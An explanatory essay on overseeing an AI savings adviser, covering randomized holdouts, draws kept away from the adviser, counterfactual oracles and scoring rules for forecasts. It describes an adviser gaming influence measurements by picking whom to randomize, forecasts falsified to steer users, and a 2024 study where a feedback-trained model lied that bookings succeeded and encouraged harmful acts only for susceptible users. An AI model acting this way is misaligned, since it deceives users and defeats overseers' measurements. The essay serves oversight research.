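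Batistoni and colleagues then used a form of prediction-powered inference to combine the predictions with real responses. In Sweden, the gain in precision was equivalent to adding at most 15% more participants, or about 250 people. A simple regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes did nearly as well. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers replaced each predicted probability with a simulated yes or no.

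In Ghana, the predictions brought no detectable gain. Spreading the same number of real participants over more villages would have reduced the standard error by 31–41%.

Most of these tests used models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones may predict effects more accurately. A company can find out only by comparing their predictions with real responses to its own advice. Real responses can also improve the predictions. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) halved the typical error in the estimated effects on individuals by adjusting the predictions with real answers from a quarter of the participants.

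### Let predictions choose what to test

Predictions can make an estimate more precise when it is based on real responses to the same advice. They can also help decide which advice to test, which Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate". If the savings company has 20 new ways to word M, a language model could rank them and the company could run a trial of the top five. The company should also test a few chosen at random from the other 15, because otherwise it would never find out if the model had ranked a good wording too low.

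Predictions can't replace responses to advice that nobody has received, because there are no actual responses to correct them with. The company can usually collect some fairly easily. If it gave M to 100 randomly chosen anxious users, it could estimate the share who move to within about 9 points. By contrast, the predictions of the four models trained on related studies differed by 50 points on the effect of a single payment.

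## Oversee an adviser that shapes many decisions

An adviser that chooses its advice also chooses what evidence there will be of its influence. If the savings assistant stops saying M to anxious users, the log stops recording how they respond to it, whether the assistant stopped because of a sensible safety rule or to avoid scrutiny. Giving M to 100 randomly chosen anxious users would show how such users respond, but somebody has to make the assistant do it.

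The evidence can become misleading even if nobody intends it. Suppose a company trains its assistant to have little measured influence on decisions, and lets it choose which users to randomize between M and S. Training will favour versions that choose confident users. M shifts their decisions by only 10 points, so the company will report an effect of 10 points instead of 15.

### Keep the random draw away from the adviser

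An overseer, such as a regulator, an auditor or a team inside the company, can prevent this by not letting the adviser make the random choice itself. The adviser submits its preferred advice and any acceptable alternatives. A program that the overseer controls then selects one at random, with probabilities the adviser can't change, and sends it to the user. The adviser must also be unable to tell which conversations count towards the measurement, since it might behave differently in them.

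*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a similar split between one part of the system, which estimates probabilities, and a separate deployment layer, which decides whether to release an answer, withhold it or check it against a safety rule first. That layer exists for safety, but it would also be a natural place for the random draw.

The overseer needs the adviser's full input and the probabilities used in each draw. She also needs a record of decisions that doesn't pass through the adviser, such as the bank's list of transfers, because the adviser could influence what users report to it.

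The overseer needs a standing holdout to measure the assistant's whole influence, and not just the effect of M relative to S. The holdout is a random share of users who never receive the advice. The company gives them either nothing or a substitute, such as a page of neutral information about savings.

### How many people to hold out

The required size depends mainly on the smallest effect the overseer wants to detect. If the rest of the users greatly outnumber the holdout, the number of people to hold out is about

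n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the share of people who make the decision and δ is the effect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ. For a decision that half of all people make, the formula gives these sizes:

| Smallest effect to detect | People held out |
| --- | --- |
| 5 points | 800 |
| 1 point | 20,000 |
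| 0.5 points | 78,000 |
| 0.1 points | 2 million |

Detecting an effect half as large requires a holdout four times as large. A holdout of 20,000 people is 0.2% of the users of an assistant with 10 million. A company with 100,000 users would have to hold out about 27,000 of them to detect the same 1-point effect, because the advised group would no longer be much larger than the holdout.

These numbers assume that everyone in the comparison would have received advice. Suppose the overseer assigns people to the holdout when they open an account, and only one in five ever asks the assistant anything. An effect of 1 point on those who ask becomes 0.2 points on average, and the holdout has to grow to about 490,000 people. The overseer can avoid this by assigning people when they first ask for advice, before the assistant answers.

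The overseer also needs enough people in each group she wants to report on. Finding a 1-point effect separately among anxious and confident users takes about 20,000 held-out users of each kind.

### Forecasts that count only when nobody reads them

Advice often includes a forecast, and a forecast can change what it predicts. If an assistant tells millions of investors that a company will prosper, their money may help it prosper. An adviser rewarded for accuracy could then do well by choosing forecasts that make themselves come true.

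In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) discuss oracles, AIs that only answer questions. They worry that an oracle far more capable than a savings assistant could word its answers to trick people into giving it more control. As a remedy, they propose a counterfactual oracle.

1. The oracle answers a question, such as what a company's profit will be.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs and nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the real profit and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.
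3. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the actual result, o is the answer, and S is a scoring rule under which the best answer is the expected value of F. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected result in a world where the answer stays unread.

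*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the AI has no incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

The erased answers are in effect a holdout that also trains the adviser. Like the bail recommendations that Dane County staff calculated but didn't show to the judge, they were made for cases they didn't influence. The adviser learns from how those cases turn out, so an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tries it after an erasure.

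*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that erases answers only inside the model the system uses for planning. Users then never lose an answer, but the quality of the forecasts depends on how well the model represents a world without those answers.

Other AIs also complicate the forecast. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first will forecast a world in which they have read the second one's answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that one probably has to ask about a world with no powerful AIs, because imagining that nobody sees this particular prediction isn't enough. Holdouts can't supply cases from such a world today.

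### The answer for a world the reader is not in

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's errors fell to zero when its forecasts were erased and no one saw them, but not when people saw them, because it had learned to predict what each company would earn without a visible forecast.

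Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this is the wrong thing to tell a reader, because the answer assumes that nobody will read it. Whoever asked for the answer knew that reading it would make this assumption false. For example, if an investor reads "6", the profit is 7.8.

The obvious alternative is a forecast that remains true after people have read it. In this example that is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Other cases can have several such forecasts. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will read the reply. Either 10% or 90% would prove accurate, because announcing 10% discourages everyone and announcing 90% attracts money, so the oracle's choice of forecast determines the startup's chance of success.

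Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range under a rule fixed in advance, so that it has nothing to choose. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen without an answer to the value reached by repeatedly adjusting the forecast for its own effect. For the company, the forecast goes from 6 to 7.8, then 8.9, and eventually 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5". This range is honest but may be too vague to help an investor.

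The objection has less force for an overseer, who can use the answer of 6 even when it is wrong for the person deciding. She wants to know how much the forecast changed the profit, so she needs the profit that would have occurred without it. The forecast's influence is the difference between that 6 and the actual 7.8, which is 1.8.

### Forecasts about the option nobody took

An adviser can also forecast the result of each option separately, for example what will happen if Ruth buys the fund and what will happen if she doesn't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such forecasts can stay correct after people read them, provided they affect the result only by influencing which option people choose. This condition would fail if an optimistic forecast also made Ruth less likely to panic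 and sell.

However, only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against what happens. Suppose Ruth wants to reach a savings target, and the assistant correctly believes that she has a 50% chance with the fund and a 20% chance if she leaves her savings where they are. Her bank automatically takes the option with the higher forecast. The assistant earns $1 minus the squared error of the forecast for that option, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

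An honest assistant earns $0.75, because a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens. But if it claims that the fund has no chance, the bank leaves the savings alone. The 20% forecast is then tested and has an average squared error of 0.16, so the assistant earns $0.84. The false forecast pays better because it steers Ruth to the more predictable option, and nobody finds out that it was false.

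Competition between experts doesn't solve the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy in a market that pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert knows solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, since she didn't improve the forecast for wind. If she also claims wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

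Othman and Sandholm first noticed this difficulty in 2010 and showed that no payment scheme can guarantee honest forecasts for every option if the choice follows mechanically from the forecasts. Chen and colleagues prove that making the choice partly random solves the problem. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the payment for the chosen option by its chance. If the bank takes the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, it multiplies any payment for the rarer option by 20.

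| Average payment to the assistant | Honest forecasts (fund 50%, no change 20%) | False forecasts (fund 0%, no change 20%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank always takes the higher forecast | $0.75 | $0.84 |
| 95/5 draw, when the fund is chosen | $0.79 | $10.00 |
| 95/5 draw, when nothing changes | $16.80 | $0.88 |
| 95/5 draw, overall | $1.59 | $1.34 |

Honesty now pays 25 cents more. The overall payment is the same as if the bank tested both forecasts every time, because the division exactly offsets how rarely it tests one of them. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any might be graded and the rarely graded ones count for more.

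The drawback is that Ruth's bank must sometimes take the option it believes is worse. The bank can make this as rare as it likes, but if the chance were one in 1,000, it would have to multiply the payment by 1,000, and the assistant's earnings would depend almost entirely on a few draws.

An overseer can randomize the advice and leave the decision to the saver, since few savers would accept a random decision about their money. The assistant forecasts how likely an anxious user is to move her savings after M and after S, and the overseer's program sends one of the two. If the program sends M with a probability of 5%, the forecast for M counts 20 times when it is tested. This is inverse propensity scoring again, used here to reward forecasts rather than evaluate a policy. Boeken and colleagues warn that the method requires the probabilities or an unbiased estimate of the weights, so the overseer's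 control over the draw matters here too.

Some forecasts don't need the protection of the random draw. For example, anyone can check a forecast of the fund's price, because the price is public whether or not Ruth buys. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) suggests scoring recommendations against outcomes of this kind. But forecasts of how Ruth would have responded to advice she never received need the random draw, because nobody can observe that response.

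### Pay for good results instead of accurate forecasts

If the user always follows the recommendation, an overseer can still elicit the best option and its expected value to the user. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as the risk of a large loss, gives the adviser an incentive to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. They also show that every sound reward scheme amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the user's result. For example, an assistant that receives 1% of what Ruth gains has a reason to recommend what is best for her.

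This works only as well as the measure of her gain. If the share depends on her balance after a year, it gives the assistant no incentive to consider whether she sleeps badly or needs the money in the second year. Many real advisers also have their own interest in what she chooses. If a company earns a $50 commission on the fund, a small reward for accuracy won't stop it from slanting its forecasts.

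*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that compensate an expert for decisions that go against her interests. Here, they would make up the $50 lost when Ruth stays put. But Chen and colleagues note that the method assumes the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. That assumption is reasonable for the fund's price but not for Ruth's finances.

### Advisers trained on approval

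Companies have mostly trained their models on what people say they like, which is easy to collect because users click a thumbs up or down for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested where this could lead by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, to maximize ratings from simulated users.

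In one setting, users described a temptation such as drugs or theft, and the model learned to encourage them because some users rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In another setting, users asked the model to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of travelling. An overseer could have discovered this by checking the airline's records, even though user ratings would have made the model look helpful.

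The obvious safeguards did poorly. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the model from lying about bookings but taught it to discourage users from booking, which is harder to notice. Adding safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

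These results date from 2024, and the experiments involved no real users. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would have been costly and might have been unethical. The experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it has produced the same behavior in deployed products. *Position* (2026) points to OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as evidence that training for short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests.

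A later study, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), complicates the explanation. It measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, after each stage of training in three open models. Before preference training, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it showed afterwards. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Much of the sycophancy seems to come from the texts and example answers that models learn from earlier.

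This doesn't show that training on approval is safe. The three models learned from pairs of better and worse answers to general prompts, whereas the 2024 experiments rewarded a model for pleasing the person it was talking to. Average sycophancy scores are also the kind of measure that failed to detect the targeted behaviour.

User approval is a poor measure in any case. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts and had 200 people discuss political questions with it. On a separate test, the model kept to correct answers under pressure 82% of the time when prompted to put accuracy before agreement, 60% with no such prompt, and 9% when prompted to flatter. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. The study detected no difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions, but with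 about 50 people per version, it could easily have missed one. A company that chose among these versions by user ratings would have rejected the most accurate one.

An overseer who looks only at averages could miss a model that targets a few people. If the model shifts the decisions of 2% of users by 30 percentage points and affects nobody else, the average effect is 0.6 points, and detecting it takes a holdout of about 55,000 users. If the overseer knew which users were susceptible, she would need only about two dozen of them in the holdout. It is therefore worth looking for groups with unusually large effects, using traits the adviser could infer from the conversation.

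### Penalize changes in what people want

Some researchers have proposed penalizing an AI system for changing people's preferences. In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues suggested estimating how a recommender system would shift its users' preferences and training it to avoid shifts beyond those caused by a system considered safe. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed training a system so that it gains nothing by changing sensitive things such as a user's opinions. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

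A standing holdout could provide the comparison for such a penalty. Suppose that after a year, 60% of the savings assistant's users say they are comfortable with risk, compared with 50% of the holdout. The assistant has then raised that share by 10 percentage points, and the company could reduce the assistant's reward accordingly.

But people's preferences also change because they learn something. A user may become comfortable with risk because the assistant explained inflation to her, or because it kept telling her that cautious people are cowards. The holdout shows the same 10 points in both cases, and a penalty on the total would discourage the explanation as much as the insults.

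### When influence becomes manipulation

A large effect on decisions doesn't show that the advice was bad. An assistant that warns people about a fraudulent investment should change many decisions, and an overseer should worry if it doesn't. Manipulation can also have little effect. When Google DeepMind prompted a model to be manipulative, it changed minds on public policy no more often than with the ordinary prompt. To judge whether advice was manipulative, an overseer has to examine how it influenced people and how they fared, as well as how many followed it.

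The European Union's AI Act combines these questions in a single ban, which has applied since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

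The words "would not have otherwise taken" describe a missing potential decision, so methods for estimating such decisions are relevant to that part of the test. The hard part is choosing the right comparison. Suppose 30% of anxious users move their savings after a manipulative version of M tells them that their families will suffer if they do nothing. Suppose also that 10% would move their savings after S, and 26% after an honest version of M. The recommendation and the technique together raise the share by 20 points, but the technique accounts for only 4. Because the ban concerns techniques, the 4 points are the more relevant figure. Measuring them requires a trial that varies the technique while keeping the recommendation the same.

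Such a trial can establish that some people in a group decided differently. If 100,000 anxious users received the manipulative version, at least 4,000 of them moved their savings who would not have done so after the honest version, but nobody could tell which users these were.

For one anxious user who moved, the same figures imply a probability of at least 4/30, or 13%, that she wouldn't have moved after the honest version. The probability that she wouldn't have moved after S is at least 20/30, or 67%. A court that asked whether she would more likely than not have decided differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on which alternative it used for comparison. The 13% figure is only a minimum, so it wouldn't prove that the technique made no difference to her.

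Researchers need evidence beyond users' decisions for the other parts of the test. To assess whether a technique impaired users' judgement, they could ask both groups what the fund costs and how much they might lose. If those who saw the manipulative version understood less, that would support a finding of impairment. To show harm, researchers need records of what happened after the decision, such as debts or losses, again compared between randomized groups.

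### Withhold good advice or test bad advice

A holdout denies some people advice that may be good for them. If the savings assistant improves one decision in 100, holding out 20,000 of 10 million users leaves about 200 people with a worse decision. If it worsens one decision in 100, nearly 100,000 people are worse off, and without the holdout nobody might notice the harm. The case for a holdout is strongest while it is unclear whether the advice helps, and weakens as evidence accumulates. For advice on chest pain, where a single missed warning could be fatal, a holdout may never be justified.

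The overseer can reduce what held-out users lose by giving them the previous version of the assistant or ordinary written guidance. She can also exempt emergencies from the holdout and set a rule in advance for ending it once the benefit is clear. Each concession changes what she measures. For example, if held-out users get the old assistant, she can't detect a harm that both versions cause by comparing the two groups.

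Consent raises a similar conflict. When they sign up, users could agree that a random few of them will receive different advice or none. Telling them which group they are in when they ask for advice would be more open, but a user who knows she isn't getting the usual advice may ask another AI.

An overseer would find it much harder to defend randomly giving people advice she believes is harmful than withholding advice that might be good. She can randomize only among options that a competent adviser could reasonably recommend, but this limits what she can learn, because the log will have no overlap with a policy that gives worse advice.

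If an adviser is already giving suspect advice, however, a trial can withdraw that advice from a random half of users before withdrawing it from everyone. This leaves nobody worse off than before, though the other half keep receiving the advice for a while. Once the harm is clear, there is no good reason to continue the trial. For advice nobody has yet given, researchers can use simulated users or imaginary money, though real people might not respond the same way.

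### Effects that reach the holdout too

Some effects take years to appear. A user who relies on the assistant for every decision may stop learning about money, and the damage shows only when she has to decide without it. To measure this, the overseer has to keep the same people in the holdout for years, which is less fair to them than having people take turns. The holdout also shrinks as people leave. If 10% leave each year, 20,000 people become about 12,000 after five years. If the people who leave the holdout differ from those who leave the assistant, the remaining groups are no longer alike.

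A holdout of individuals can't measure an effect that the assistant has on everyone. Suppose so many people follow its advice that buying the fund becomes normal, and savers who have never used the assistant hear about the fund from friends. The share of advised users who move their savings into the fund rises from 50% to 60%, and the share in the holdout rises from 35% to 45%. The gap between the groups is still 15 points, but the assistant's total influence on its users has grown to 25 points. The same problem arises if the advice drives up the fund's price or leads banks to change what they offer.

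Withholding the adviser from whole towns or regions would capture more of this, but a country has few regions, and news and prices cross their borders. If people everywhere use the adviser, the overseer may only be able to compare the years before and after its launch.
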